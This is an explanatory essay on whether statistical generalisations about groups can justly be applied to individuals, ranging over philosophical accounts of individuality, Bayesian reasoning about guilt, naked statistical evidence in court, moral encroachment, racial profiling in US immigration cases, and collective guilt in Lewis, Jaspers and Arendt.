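Eidelson's account thus relies on people having some control over their lives, but it doesn't require ignoring what they can't control. Sometimes we need to know about unchosen traits to understand people's choices. Suppose a graduate school treats close contact with professors as a sign of initiative. Eidelson cites experimental evidence that professors are more likely to respond to white men who seek such contact. The same record may therefore show more initiative in a Black woman than in a white man, and a committee that refuses to consider race and sex will underrate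 her.

The man on the bus is a problem for this account too. He can meet both conditions, because he has no reasonable access to evidence about the protesters' lives and may think that they freely chose to act on bad desires. Liu and Liang object that babies can suffer discrimination before they have shaped their lives at all. They also describe people who find Asian men unattractive because of a supposed "Asian appearance" that many Asian men don't have. An Asian man could reasonably complain that nobody had looked at him in particular, even though he didn't choose his face. Eidelson can reply that disrespect for autonomy is only one of the wrongs in discrimination, but this complaint sounds like one about not being treated as an individual.

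### Treating people as agents, alone or together

Munch and Knudsen think the complaint is about agency, which is less demanding than autonomy. An agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause what the agent does. Their Agency Attunement Account requires us to recognise people as agents and to attribute actions to the right agent, which may be one person, several people acting together, or an organisation. So when we judge what one person has done or will do, our evidence must bear on how that person exercises agency.

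They compare the parent who takes someone in a white coat for a doctor with Parker, a college admissions officer who rejects an applicant called Muhammad. Parker takes the name as a sign that Muhammad belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Being a doctor explains both why someone wears a white coat in a hospital and why they would help a sick child. Belonging to a racial group does not by itself explain why anyone would commit a crime. The parent's generalisation therefore tracks agency in a way that Parker's does not.

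Mara's age is harder to classify. "She'll leave because she's 23" needs a link between her age and her decision, such as uncertainty about what career she wants. If the owner has no reason to think that Mara is uncertain, the figure probably doesn't bear on her agency. The rejection then fails the test even if there was no file to read, because Munch and Knudsen ask whether the evidence suits the question, not whether the employer made a reasonable effort. A false figure presumably fails too, even if it came from a respectable source. A year of travelling is more likely to pass, since a liking for change could explain both the travel and a later resignation.

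But people can invent such explanations for almost any statistic. Parker could say that Muhammad's group has a culture of crime that shapes what its members want. Munch and Knudsen require a plausible causal story, so their view depends heavily on how strictly we judge plausibility.

Their account also implies that we can fail people by ignoring their group. Suppose a college that teaches through collaboration asks students to apply in pairs. Muhammad and Jenny send a joint letter, but Parker ignores it and scores their CVs separately. They can't complain that Parker failed to treat them as individuals, because he treated them *only* as individuals. In another example, a conservative union of African American students votes against a university's diversity policy and announces this on its website. The dean reads this, then tells the union's representatives that a group like theirs will surely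 appreciate the policy. Even if all the representatives privately like the policy, the dean has ignored the union's vote.

This applies only to groups that can act. The militia in the earlier example had orders and a plan, so describing the burning as twenty unconnected acts of arson would miss something important. The 10,000 people it recruited from had no joint plan. An outsider who says that "this people" burned the village may be assuming they had one and overlooking what each of them did.

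Munch and Knudsen separate agency from autonomy with the case of Mohsen, whose addiction has destroyed his capacity for autonomous choice. He applies for a job at a grocery shop, and the manager rejects him because she has often seen him behave erratically. She treats him as an individual because she relies on his own conduct. If she rejected him because of a racial statistic instead, she would fail to treat him as an individual, even though he has no autonomy for her to disregard.

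Munch and Knudsen regard failing to treat someone as an individual as essentially a mistake in reasoning, not a moral one. Muhammad might hear the crime statistic and conclude from that alone that he will become a criminal. He has reasoned badly about himself, but it isn't clear that he has wronged anyone. When Parker reasons the same way, we need a further principle to explain the wrong, such as that it is unfair to penalise people for what we can't attribute to them. This fits Beeghly's conclusion that the complaint about individuality isn't sufficient on its own.

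### Evidence that applies to this person

Schauer's argument leaves open the possibility that some generalisations are more individual than others. Liu and Liang defend this idea with the case of Austin, a forty-year-old white businessman standing beside a young Chinese woman outside a Shanghai shopping mall. A flower seller assumes they are a couple. In one version, the seller relies on ten years of company research showing that such pairs in this district are usually couples. In another, the seller has overheard Austin say "sweetie" in Chinese, apparently to the woman, though he was on the phone to his daughter.

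The seller generalises and is wrong both times, but Austin would probably mind the inference from research more. Liu and Liang explain this by asking why each generalisation holds. They count evidence as individualised if we can reasonably believe that what makes the generalisation hold is true of this person. The social meaning of "sweetie" applies to Austin's use of the word as much as to anyone else's, whereas the research shows only how often pairs of a certain type are couples.

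Respecting individuality then means giving individualised evidence priority, other things being equal. Liu and Liang treat this respect as a matter of degree, and they propose a test for whether a belief shows enough of it:

sum of (support × cost) > sum of (counter-evidence × impact ÷ cost)

The left side covers evidence the believer considered, multiplying how strongly each piece supports the belief by how hard it was to obtain. The right side covers evidence the believer neglected, multiplying how strongly each piece counts against the belief by the belief's impact on the person, then dividing by how hard the evidence would be to obtain. If the believer used only group statistics and neglected individualised evidence, the left side must be *much* greater.

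Suppose, using invented numbers, that Mara's age is evidence that she will leave, with a strength of 0.2, and costs 1 to find out. Her file is evidence against that belief, with a strength of 0.3, and costs 2 to read. The impact on her is 4. The left side is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.6, so the owner fails. If the file cost 10 to get, the right side would be 0.12, which is not much less than 0.2, so the owner would probably still fail. If it cost 100, the right side would be 0.012, and rejecting her without the file would be acceptable.

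The formula matches the sensible idea that employers should make more effort when more is at stake. But it also gives an owner a higher score on the left side for paying more to learn the same date of birth, which is odd.

Giving priority to individualised evidence can also make beliefs less accurate. In another of Liu and Liang's examples, 90% of the Buddhists in some population have a disease, and John, a Buddhist, tests negative on a test that is 90% reliable. Liu and Liang think we should rely mainly on the test. But if 100 Buddhists take it, and it is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, then 9 of the 90 sick people test negative, and so do 9 of the 10 healthy people. Half of those who test negative are therefore sick.

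Liu and Liang reply that statisticians often give less weight to population figures when the individual data are good. That makes sense when the population figure is doubtful, but here we know it. John would presumably rather have a doctor who took his religion into account.

Their distinction is also hard to apply to groups that people are born into. They say that if a bank robber fled in a red Toyota, driving one near the bank is individualised evidence, because there is a logical link between driving such a car and being the robber. They say there is no such link in racial profiling, where the police know only that a group has a higher crime rate. But the militia recruited all its men from one people. By the same reasoning, a man's membership of that people seems to be individualised evidence that he burned the village, yet he would surely complain that the soldiers at the checkpoint had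 judged him by his group.

### Where control comes in

The table shows whether the owner treats Mara as an individual in five versions of her case. In every version the owner accepts that Mara could choose to stay, and so meets Eidelson's agency condition.

| What the owner does | Lippert-Rasmussen | Eidelson | Munch and Knudsen | Liu and Liang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the file unread and relies on a true figure about age | No | No | Probably not | No |
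| Reads the file and weighs it fairly with the true figure | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, if age decides it | Yes, if the file gets priority |
| Has no file and relies on the true figure | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Has no file and reasonably trusts a false figure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has no file and relies on a true figure about people who travel | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Neither Lippert-Rasmussen's account nor Liu and Liang's depends on control. Liu and Liang count the medical test as individualised evidence but not the figure about Buddhists, even though John may have chosen Buddhism and didn't choose the condition of his body. Munch and Knudsen require that people act, but Mohsen's case shows that people needn't have much control over what they do.

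Only Eidelson gives control a central place, though his objection differs from the control argument's objection to holding unchosen traits against people. He objects to ignoring what people have chosen, so someone who joined a group freely can make the complaint too. If a man assumes that everyone who votes for a certain party beats their children, a voter who has been a patient father for fifteen years can object that, although he chose the party, the man is judging him by his group and ignoring how he chose to treat his children.

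## Group statistics as evidence of an individual's guilt

The belief that a party's voters beat their children was baseless. Cases where the belief about the group is true are harder. Most of the militiamen, for example, helped burn the village. Suppose soldiers arrest one of them and know only that he belonged to the militia. How sure can they be that he is guilty?

If guilt means taking part knowingly, 80 of the 100 men are guilty. If the soldiers were equally likely to arrest any of the 100, the probability that this man is guilty is 0.8.

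Now suppose they know only that he belongs to the people from which the militia recruited. That people has 10,000 members, so the probability that he is guilty is 80 ÷ 10,000, or 0.008. This is higher than for a foreigner, whose probability is zero because the militia took no foreigners. But 124 out of every 125 members are innocent.

The probability also depends on which group we put him in. If all the militiamen came from the people's 2,500 men of fighting age, the probability for a man of that age is 3.2%, four times as high. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) has a similar example about Mr John, who has a 60% chance of cheating on his tax according to the statistics for self-employed businessmen like him. His lawyer can reply that he is a faithful churchgoer, and that far fewer than half of churchgoers cheat. Both figures could be right, but neither gives the rate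 for self-employed businessmen who are also faithful churchgoers.

### Adding an alibi

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds of guilt = old odds of guilt × (chance of this evidence if he is guilty ÷ chance of this evidence if he is innocent)

The militiaman's odds of guilt start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Then a cook testifies that the militiaman was peeling potatoes in camp all day and missed the meeting where the officers explained the plan. Suppose such testimony is eight times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. His new odds of guilt are 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, which is a probability of one third.

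Counting the men gives the same answer. If the cook would say this about 80% of the 20 innocent men and 10% of the 80 guilty ones, she would say it about 24 men, of whom 16 are innocent and 8 are guilty.

An outsider who refuses to hear the cook because "they're all guilty" fails Allport's test of openness to evidence. Ignoring the man's membership would also be a mistake. Someone who did so and started from even odds would end at 1 to 8, about an 11% probability of guilt, and would be much too confident of the man's innocence.

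Evidence against someone needs to be very strong if few people in the group are guilty. The odds that a random member of the whole people is guilty are 1 to 124. Suppose the soldiers have a test for traces of fuel that is positive for 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. If they test all 10,000 people, 64 guilty people and 992 innocent ones will test positive. Only about 6% of those who test positive are guilty, even though a guilty person is eight times as likely to test positive as an innocent one.

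*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) discusses this problem in predicting rare violence and concludes that the label "high-risk" often implies much more confidence than the evidence supports. American courts also have not agreed on how probable a future crime must be to justify detaining someone before trial, a question raised by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson.

### The prisoners and the gatecrashers

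A case that the legal scholar Charles Nesson invented in 1979 shows that the objection to convicting the militiaman in a criminal court is not simply that 80% is too low. A witness, too far away to recognise faces, watches 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard. One prisoner hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. He then comes out and mixes with the rest. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be a murderer, but most people would not convict any of them on this evidence.

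In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a hypothetical civil case. A rodeo issued no tickets, and only 499 of its 1,000 spectators paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 0.501. Yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win. If they could win against one spectator, they could win against all 1,000, and 499 people would pay twice.

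Likewise, if the 60% figure were enough to convict Mr John, a court could convict every self-employed businessman at once.

This explains some of the discomfort but probably not all of it. If a court convicts all 25 prisoners, it is certain to convict one innocent man. Yet most people accept convictions in murder trials where a witness's evidence makes guilt 96% likely. A court that convicts in 25 unrelated trials of this kind will also convict one innocent person on average, and there is about a 64% chance that it will convict at least one.

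People seem to object to statistical evidence itself, not only to the risk of error. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells gave people different versions of a case about a bus accident. When told that one company ran 80% of the buses on the road, people thought it about 80% likely that the company was responsible, but few found it liable. Many more found it liable when the evidence came from a witness who was right 80% of the time.

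One explanation is that a real prosecutor who offers only a head count looks suspicious, since a juror may wonder why nobody looked for blood on the prisoners' clothes. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) mentions a suggestion by the legal scholar David Kaye that a juror's confidence need not match the statistic. A juror who suspects that the prosecutor is hiding something could reasonably be less than 96% sure. But the paper also considers an abstract version of the gatecrasher case that sets aside such practical doubts, and the puzzle is then why a court should still refuse to rely on the number.

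### What could be missing from a statistic

All evidence relies on generalisations, so it isn't enough to object that statistics are general. Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower difference between the head count and a witness's testimony.

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the difference is causal. A witness who recognises a prisoner usually does so because she saw him hit the guard, so his guilt helps to explain her testimony. The head count is equally good evidence against all 25 men, including the one in the shed. Thomson thought a court should rely on evidence only if it is connected in this way to the particular defendant's guilt.

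But each murderer's guilt did help to cause the head count. If prisoner 7 is guilty, the witness saw his blows from the wall, and they are part of why she counted 24 attackers. Thomson could reply that this isn't the right sort of causal link, but then we need to know which sort is right.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested in 2012 that we should ask whether we would still have had the evidence if the defendant had been innocent. Evidence is *sensitive* if we probably would not have had it. If prisoner 7 had stayed out of the attack, a good witness would not have picked him out. But given the head count, each man would still have been very likely to be guilty, and a court that relied on it would have convicted prisoner 7 anyway.

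Good evidence can fail this test too. Suppose a camera films a militiaman setting fire to a roof. His commander had secretly decided that if he refused, his identical twin would do it instead, but the twin spent the day in camp with a dozen reliable witnesses. The film isn't sensitive, because it would have looked the same if the man had refused. It still seems good enough to convict him, and the commander's secret plan seems irrelevant.

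According to Martin Smith, evidence gives a claim *normal support* if it would be abnormal, and require a special explanation, for the claim to be false despite the evidence. If the witness names prisoner 7 and he is innocent, there must be some explanation for the error, such as that she lied, the light was bad, or he looks like someone else. If the head count is correct and prisoner 7 is innocent, no such explanation is needed, because one of the 25 had to be the innocent one.

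DNA evidence is a problem for Smith's account. Suppose police find DNA on a murder weapon with a profile that one in a million unrelated people would share, and it matches a man in their database. If the DNA isn't his, the match may just be a coincidence, which needs no more explanation than a lottery win. So the match doesn't seem to give normal support to the claim that the DNA is his. Some people will conclude that courts shouldn't convict on a DNA match alone, but it would be strange if even a one-in-a-trillion match were worse evidence than a stranger's glimpse of a face.

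The last explanation is about incentives and needs no special theory of evidence. Suppose the penalty for killing the guard is 20 years. If courts convict on the head count, a prisoner who hides in the shed gets the same 20 years as the others, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to hide. Suppose instead that courts require evidence about the individual, and as a result convict 30% of the killers and 1% of the innocent. A prisoner who joins in can then expect an average of 6 years, while one who hides can expect about 10 weeks.

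Enoch, Spectre and Fisher use this argument to explain why sensitivity should matter to a legal system. It is a good reason for a general policy, but it depends on people knowing roughly what courts will do. Few prisoners would guess beforehand that the only witness would be too far away to see faces. The argument also leaves out the complaint of an innocent prisoner, who would object to his conviction even if nobody else heard of it and it changed nobody's behaviour.

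### The case for convicting on the numbers

Some philosophers think the refusal to convict is a mistake. In 2019, Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan gave a qualified defence of the view that a high enough probability of guilt is sufficient for conviction. David Papineau has argued that courts do harm by demanding something like knowledge when they could use probabilities. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) recommends Bayesian methods for evaluating all kinds of evidence, but leaves criminal trials for later work.

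The best argument for convicting on head counts is that a smaller share of the people convicted would be innocent. Suppose a court accepts witnesses whose evidence makes guilt 90% likely but rejects head counts that make it 96% likely. About 10 of every 100 people it convicts on such testimony are innocent, compared with about 4 of every 100 it could have convicted on head counts. The extra six would find little comfort in knowing that the evidence against them had a causal link to somebody's crime. Acquitting all 25 prisoners also means freeing 24 murderers to spare one innocent man.

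There is no decisive reply to this. One reply is that the state owes each defendant a reason to think that *he* did it, even if requiring one means convicting more innocent people. Another is that real head counts are seldom as reliable as Nesson's, so a rule against relying on them may prevent more mistakes than it causes. On the second reply, convicting on statistics could still be right in principle.

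Even someone who thinks so should hesitate to convict all 100 men in the militia, because 20 of them are innocent, and that is far more error than any criminal court should knowingly accept. The statistic also doesn't distinguish between degrees of guilt among the other 80.

### Moral encroachment

Outside court, people form beliefs about others without needing proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Suppose that 95% of the Black men in the building that night worked there. Was it wrong of her to believe that Franklin did too?

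Defenders of *moral encroachment* say that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher, such as when it could seriously wrong someone. Rima Basu argues that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, not only by what they do. Basu thinks we owe it to people to be careful about how we see them, and that a history of racism makes some mistakes about them worse.

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger focuses on accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled and ignoring the possibility that it is false. In Bolinger's example, someone infers that Jones is a janitor because most Salvadorans at the school are janitors. A high probability doesn't make it reasonable to stop considering the alternative if a mistake would be harmful. The harm also falls repeatedly on the same people, since everyone who reasons this way will misjudge the same few Salvadoran teachers.

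A simple calculation shows how someone could have strong evidence and still not have enough when the stakes are high. If wrongly accepting a claim does harm C, and failing to accept it when it is true does harm B, then accepting it is worthwhile on average only if its probability is above C ÷ (C + B). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly taking a guest for a servant is 9 times as bad as failing to spot a servant, the threshold is 90%, and 95% is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and 95% is too low. These ratios are invented, and Basu would probably not want to measure what we owe to people in this way.

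Critics doubt that morality is needed to explain what is wrong with such beliefs. Georgi Gardiner argues that people who rely on racial statistics have usually handled their evidence badly. Franklin was not in uniform, and he told the woman that all of the club's attendants were. Suppose that one attendant in 1,000 is out of uniform at any moment, and that guests never wear one. The odds that Franklin is an attendant start at 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Once his clothes are taken into account, they fall to 19 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%, so her belief was unreasonable by any standard.

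Stereotypes can make such mistakes more likely. In *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, Puddifoot discusses Alexandra Wilson, a Black barrister whom people at court repeatedly mistook for a defendant. Once, when she tried to enter a courtroom where she was representing a client, someone told her to wait outside for the usher. Few British barristers are Black women, but people who associate barristers with white men may remember Wilson's slips better than her successes, read innocent behaviour as out of place, and give her too little credit for what she says.

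Puddifoot thinks this creates a dilemma. People who ignore accurate statistics neglect relevant evidence, and people who rely on stereotypes are liable to misread the rest of the evidence. Both are errors in responding to evidence, so we can criticise them without saying that morality changes how much evidence a belief needs.

But we can remove the errors from the example by supposing that the attendants had no uniforms and the woman had no other evidence about Franklin. Many people would still feel that she wronged him by taking him for a servant, and Gardiner's reply would no longer explain why. A critic could answer that only handing him the coat check was wrong, since the woman could have believed that he was probably an attendant and still asked someone else or fetched the coat herself.

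Moral encroachment also doesn't address how confident a person should be. If the woman had been 95% confident that Franklin worked there without accepting that he did, Bolinger's requirement would not apply to her, but Franklin might have been just as insulted. A higher standard for belief won't answer a complaint about her confidence, though it would be odd to tell people never to be confident of what the statistics support.

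There is only a 0.8% chance that the man at the militia's checkpoint burned the village, so nobody should believe that he did, whatever the stakes. The soldiers can admit this and say they only suspect him, but then they have to justify holding him for six hours on a suspicion that is almost certainly mistaken.

### Racial profiling

Mogensen's *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* defines racial profiling as giving members of a racial or ethnic group extra police attention because officers expect the group to be overrepresented in some type of crime. Race need not be the only factor they consider. If a victim describes the mugger as a South Asian man, looking for one is not profiling, because the police are relying on a description and need no belief about how often South Asians commit muggings.

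The usual argument for profiling is efficiency. If the soldiers can question 1,000 people, they will find on average 8 guilty ones by questioning members of the group at random, and none by questioning foreigners. If the statistics are accurate, the officers are polite and unprejudiced, and the stops reduce crime, profiling seems to protect everyone, including innocent members of the group, who may also be victims of the crimes. Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser defend profiling under certain real-world conditions. They think that much of the harm critics blame on profiling comes from wider racism, of which profiling is only a visible symbol.

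Arrest statistics may be a product of profiling. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, and 1% of each group carry illegal weapons. Police stop 2,000 people from the first group and find 20 weapons, and stop 500 from the second and find 5. The first group now has four times as many arrests, though its members are no more likely to carry a weapon. An officer who looks only at the arrests will think the extra stops were justified and ask for more.

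Most of the remaining objections concern the burden on innocent people. Lever points out that most people of any race commit no crimes, and that police could use random or universal searches instead of profiling. It seems unfair to place nearly all of a heavy burden on a disadvantaged group when other methods would spread it. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy adds that profiling makes Black Americans of every class resent the police, and that this resentment makes policing more difficult. Deborah Hellman argues that profiling sends a demeaning message.

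Mogensen thinks that profiling would be wrong even if the police kept it secret and so avoided causing resentment or sending demeaning messages. Most opponents of profiling would probably agree. In a 2004 Gallup poll, 67% of Americans said that police may never use race to decide which motorists to stop.

The obvious explanation, that nobody chooses their race, has counterexamples, as the control argument did. Mogensen points out that young men pay more for car insurance, and most people accept this. Few people complained when investigators assumed in 2002 that the sniper shooting people around Washington was white.

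Mogensen thinks that using any such trait to predict what someone will do is slightly unfair, and that good reasons can easily outweigh the unfairness. Profiling Black Americans is much worse because it adds to many similar acts that together do great harm. Mogensen takes this idea from the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who compared oppression to a birdcage. Someone who looked at one wire at a time would not understand why the bird stayed in the cage, because no single wire could stop it from leaving.

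This explains why a higher insurance premium for young men and a police stop can differ so much, though both rely on statistics about unchosen traits. It also means that the same stop is a more serious wrong in one society than in another, depending on what else happens to the group. That seems right, but it means we can't tell how bad a stop is from the probability of guilt alone. An officer who stops one Black driver might also object, with some justification, that other people are responsible for most of what makes the stop so serious.

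### Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo

The US Supreme Court's *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025) arose from immigration raids around Los Angeles that began in June 2025. Officers may briefly detain someone for questioning if they have "reasonable suspicion", based on specific facts, that the person is in the country illegally. In July a district judge temporarily barred them from relying solely on any combination of four facts:

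- the person's apparent race or ethnicity
- speaking Spanish, or English with an accent
- being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop
- the type of work the person does

On 8 September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order while the government appealed. The Court gave no reasons, as a column on SCOTUSblog pointed out, and only Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote an opinion in support.

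Kavanaugh said that about 10% of the 20 million people in the Los Angeles area were there illegally. He said many of them came from Mexico or Central America, spoke little English, gathered in certain places to look for work, and did jobs that required no paperwork. In his view, ethnicity alone could not justify a stop, but it could be a "relevant factor" alongside the others. He also thought that the people suing probably had no right to a broad order about future stops, because they could not show that officers were likely to stop them again. They could still seek damages for past unlawful treatment.

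Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Sotomayor noted that nearly 47% of people in the area are Latino, and that more than 37% of people in Los Angeles County speak Spanish at home. Under earlier decisions, facts can't create reasonable suspicion if they describe "a very large category of presumably innocent" people.

Going by the figures in the two opinions, even if everyone in the area illegally were Latino, that would be roughly 10 out of every 47 Latinos, or 21%. At least 79%, more than 7 million people, would be there legally. Kavanaugh's other factors would presumably raise the probability for someone looking for day work outside a hardware shop, but neither opinion says by how much. Reasonable suspicion doesn't require a probability above 50%, so one can't conclude from these numbers that the stops were illegal.

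They do show that each side overlooks something. Sotomayor quoted the district judge's view that the four factors were "no more indicative of illegal presence in the country than of legal presence". If this means that the factors don't change the probability at all, it is almost certainly false. Kavanaugh gave the share of the whole population who were there illegally, not the share of the people stopped, and said very little about how many of the people stopped would be innocent.

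The justices also disagreed about how much a stop burdens the person stopped. Kavanaugh described brief questioning, after which citizens and legal residents go free. Sotomayor replied that officers had pushed one citizen against a fence with his arms twisted behind his back, and had taken another from his job to a warehouse. If a mistaken stop means two minutes of polite questions, a fairly low probability that the suspicion is correct might justify it. Taking someone to a warehouse would require a much higher probability. Critics now use the name "Kavanaugh stops" for long, violent or mistaken detentions, according to Greenhalgh's *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, a post for a law journal at the University of North Carolina.

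### Later rulings

In December 2025 Kavanaugh wrote, in a footnote to *Trump v. Illinois*, that officers "must not make interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity". In *More thoughts on Justice Kavanaugh's views on race, the Fourth Amendment*, Epps (2025) considers whether the word "interior" reconciles this with the September opinion, but is left puzzled. The 1975 case that let officers consider ethnicity was about stops near the Mexican border. But immigration officials count anywhere within 100 miles of a border or coast as close to the border, which on Epps's reading includes Chicago as well as Los Angeles.

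A Minnesota case tested how far Kavanaugh's reasoning depended on local numbers. The federal district court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) concerned an operation that brought more than 3,000 immigration officers to the state. About 94% of Minnesota's 76,000 Somalis are American citizens, so at most 6% could be in the country illegally, and the true share is probably far lower. The judge found that officers had stopped 23 people without reasonable suspicion, solely because of their race or ethnicity. One was shovelling snow and another was walking to a mosque.

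The government argued that officers had met two of the men at building sites of a kind "that traditionally indicate illegal aliens". The judge answered that Kavanaugh had relied on facts about Los Angeles, and nobody had produced similar facts about Minnesota. One of the two men did not say that he worked in construction. Both had shown identification, which should have ended any suspicion unless it looked false. The officers made a mistake similar to that of an outsider who hears the militiaman's alibi and doesn't revise the odds that he is guilty.

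The judge concluded in March 2026 that the government had probably maintained unconstitutional policies, but refused to issue an order against them. The operation had shrunk considerably, and the people suing had not shown that officers were likely to stop them again.

The Los Angeles case went the other way in October. In its *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the district court found that the government probably did have a policy of stopping people just because they looked Latino, or Latino and working class. By then the judge had much more evidence of what officers were doing, including their recorded remarks. One officer had described looking for "[o]lder Hispanic males" who were "just hanging around". The court also relied on the constitutional ban on choosing whom to stop just by race. This objection is separate from lack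 of evidence, because the ban applies however many of the people stopped turn out to be in the country illegally.

The order is preliminary, and the government has appealed. It covers Los Angeles and six surrounding counties but exempts ports of entry and border checkpoints, according to *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026). Officers elsewhere in the area can still stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion that the person has broken immigration law.

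## Whether a group's guilt reaches its members

So far, the soldiers at the checkpoint have needed evidence of what the man in front of them did. But if the militia or his whole people is guilty, that guilt might pass to him as a member, and the soldiers would only have to prove that he belongs.

This argument runs together three claims:

1. The militia is guilty as a body.
2. Every member of the militia is guilty.
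3. Every member must bear some of the cost.

Many things are true of a group but false of its members, as when an army surrounds a town that no soldier could surround alone. Fault may work the same way, as in Joel Feinberg's example of a train robbery. One armed man robs a carriage full of passengers, who could have overpowered him if they had rushed him together, though he would probably have shot one or two of them. Feinberg thinks we can fault the passengers as a group for not resisting, but can't blame any particular passenger for failing to be a hero. So even if the militia is guilty, it doesn't follow that every member is. Having to bear some of the cost doesn't make a member guilty either, since people can be liable without being at fault.

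According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone who writes about collective responsibility accepts the idea if it means only the sum of the members' individual responsibility. They disagree about whether a group can be responsible in some further sense. If "the militia is guilty" describes only the sum of its members' guilt, nobody can use it as evidence against a member whose guilt is in doubt, because we would need to know whether he is guilty before we could work out the sum.

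### Lewis and the burglars

The philosopher H. D. Lewis was especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), he argues that if we literally shared responsibility, we would all be to blame for each act, and the person who did it would be morally no different from the person who tried to stop it.

Lewis describes a burglary involving five people. A habitual criminal leads it and a reluctant novice helps him. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim tells them about the house, someone else covers their escape, and a dealer sells the goods. Lewis thinks it is loose talk to say that they share responsibility for the burglary. He writes, "It is not one crime that we have but many." Each is guilty of what he did, and the acquaintance, who may escape the law, could be the worst of them.

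Lewis thinks people believe in shared guilt because they confuse it with liability. A teacher who can't find out which children misbehaved may punish the whole class, and a prime minister may accept the blame for a colleague's mistake. These arrangements can be useful, but they don't make the children who behaved guilty or the prime minister a worse person.

Writing soon after the war, Lewis applied this to Germany. He thought we should ask what we could have expected of an average German, given how hard it was to foresee events and how little influence one person had on a dictatorship. He did not think this would clear everybody, since there were "many things which the ordinary citizen might have done".

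Lewis says that people are morally guilty only of conduct they themselves thought wrong. This is hard to accept, because it would make a militiaman innocent if he sincerely believed that the villagers deserved to burn, even if he had ignored every reason to doubt it. Someone can reject this claim and still agree with Lewis that guilt belongs to individuals.

A more general reply is that statements about groups don't always translate into statements about their members. Cooper (1968) imagines a schoolmaster who says, "The Third Form is responsible for my grey hair." He may mean Johnny, Mike and Charlie, but often a speaker can't name any individuals, and a list of names wouldn't mean the same thing. This seems right about the language, but it doesn't show that the Third Form is morally to blame, since bad weather can also be responsible for grey hair without being morally to blame. It also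 doesn't help the schoolmaster decide whether Charlie deserves a detention.

### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

The philosopher Karl Jaspers lectured on German guilt at Heidelberg in the winter of 1945–46 and published the lectures as *The Question of German Guilt*. In the opening lecture he told his students that he did not want to accuse anyone, "except in the case of definite crimes". Saldukaitytė (2022), in *On Metaphysical Guilt and Infinite Responsibility*, quotes a recollection that students laughed and scraped their feet on the floor when Jaspers mentioned democracy.

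Jaspers distinguished four kinds of guilt:

| Kind | What it involves | Who may judge it | Can a whole people have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Committing a crime that objective facts can prove | A court | No |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victors | Yes |
| Moral | Making wrong choices, including the choice to carry out orders | The person's own conscience | No |
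| Metaphysical | Failing in solidarity with other human beings | The person's own conscience, before God | No, though anyone may have it |

Jaspers thought that someone who is present at a murder and doesn't risk death to prevent it is metaphysically guilty, in a way that neither law nor ordinary morality can explain. He included himself among the Germans who did not go into the streets when the Nazis took their Jewish friends away. Since this guilt depends on what each person's conscience recognises, nobody can use it to accuse someone else.

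Political guilt is the only kind that Jaspers was willing to assign to all Germans, and it is a form of liability. He argued that everyone shares responsibility for how they are governed, so citizens must bear the consequences of what their state does. He kept to this distinction in *The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, a later conversation with the journalist Rudolf Augstein. There he says that everyone in Nazi Germany was in a position to know that the state was criminal, but that most people did not make this clear to themselves. In most of those cases, though not all, he speaks "only of political liability".

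Jaspers denied that the German people was a criminal, because a people has no clear boundary, since someone can be more or less German, and because it can't act morally or immorally as a person can. He also pointed out that for centuries Christians had blamed all Jews for the death of Jesus because some people in Jerusalem had a part in it. Anyone who sees that this was irrational should not reason the same way about Germans.

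One objection is that political guilt covers Germans who opposed Hitler, even those he imprisoned. Jaspers can answer that he isn't blaming them. But then "guilt" is a misleading word, because most people who hear that a former prisoner is politically guilty will think she did something wrong. It is also unclear why winning a war should make someone a good judge of what the losers owe. Jaspers seems to have meant that the victors have the power to decide, which doesn't make their decision fair.

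### Liability can pass to other people

Feinberg distinguished liability from guilt. An insurer can pay for a crash that a driver caused, but "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt".

Arendt agreed, and thought the point was worth making loudly in the United States, where many white liberals were confessing guilt about the treatment of Black Americans. She held that people can feel guilty for what others did only in a metaphorical sense.

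Arendt drew on what she had seen when she objected that saying "we are all guilty" protects the culprits. According to Saldukaitytė, she reported after visiting Germany in 1949 that the people who confessed their guilt were in many cases innocent in the ordinary sense, while those who had actually done something wrong had perfectly calm consciences. If everyone confesses, confessions no longer help us identify the culprits.

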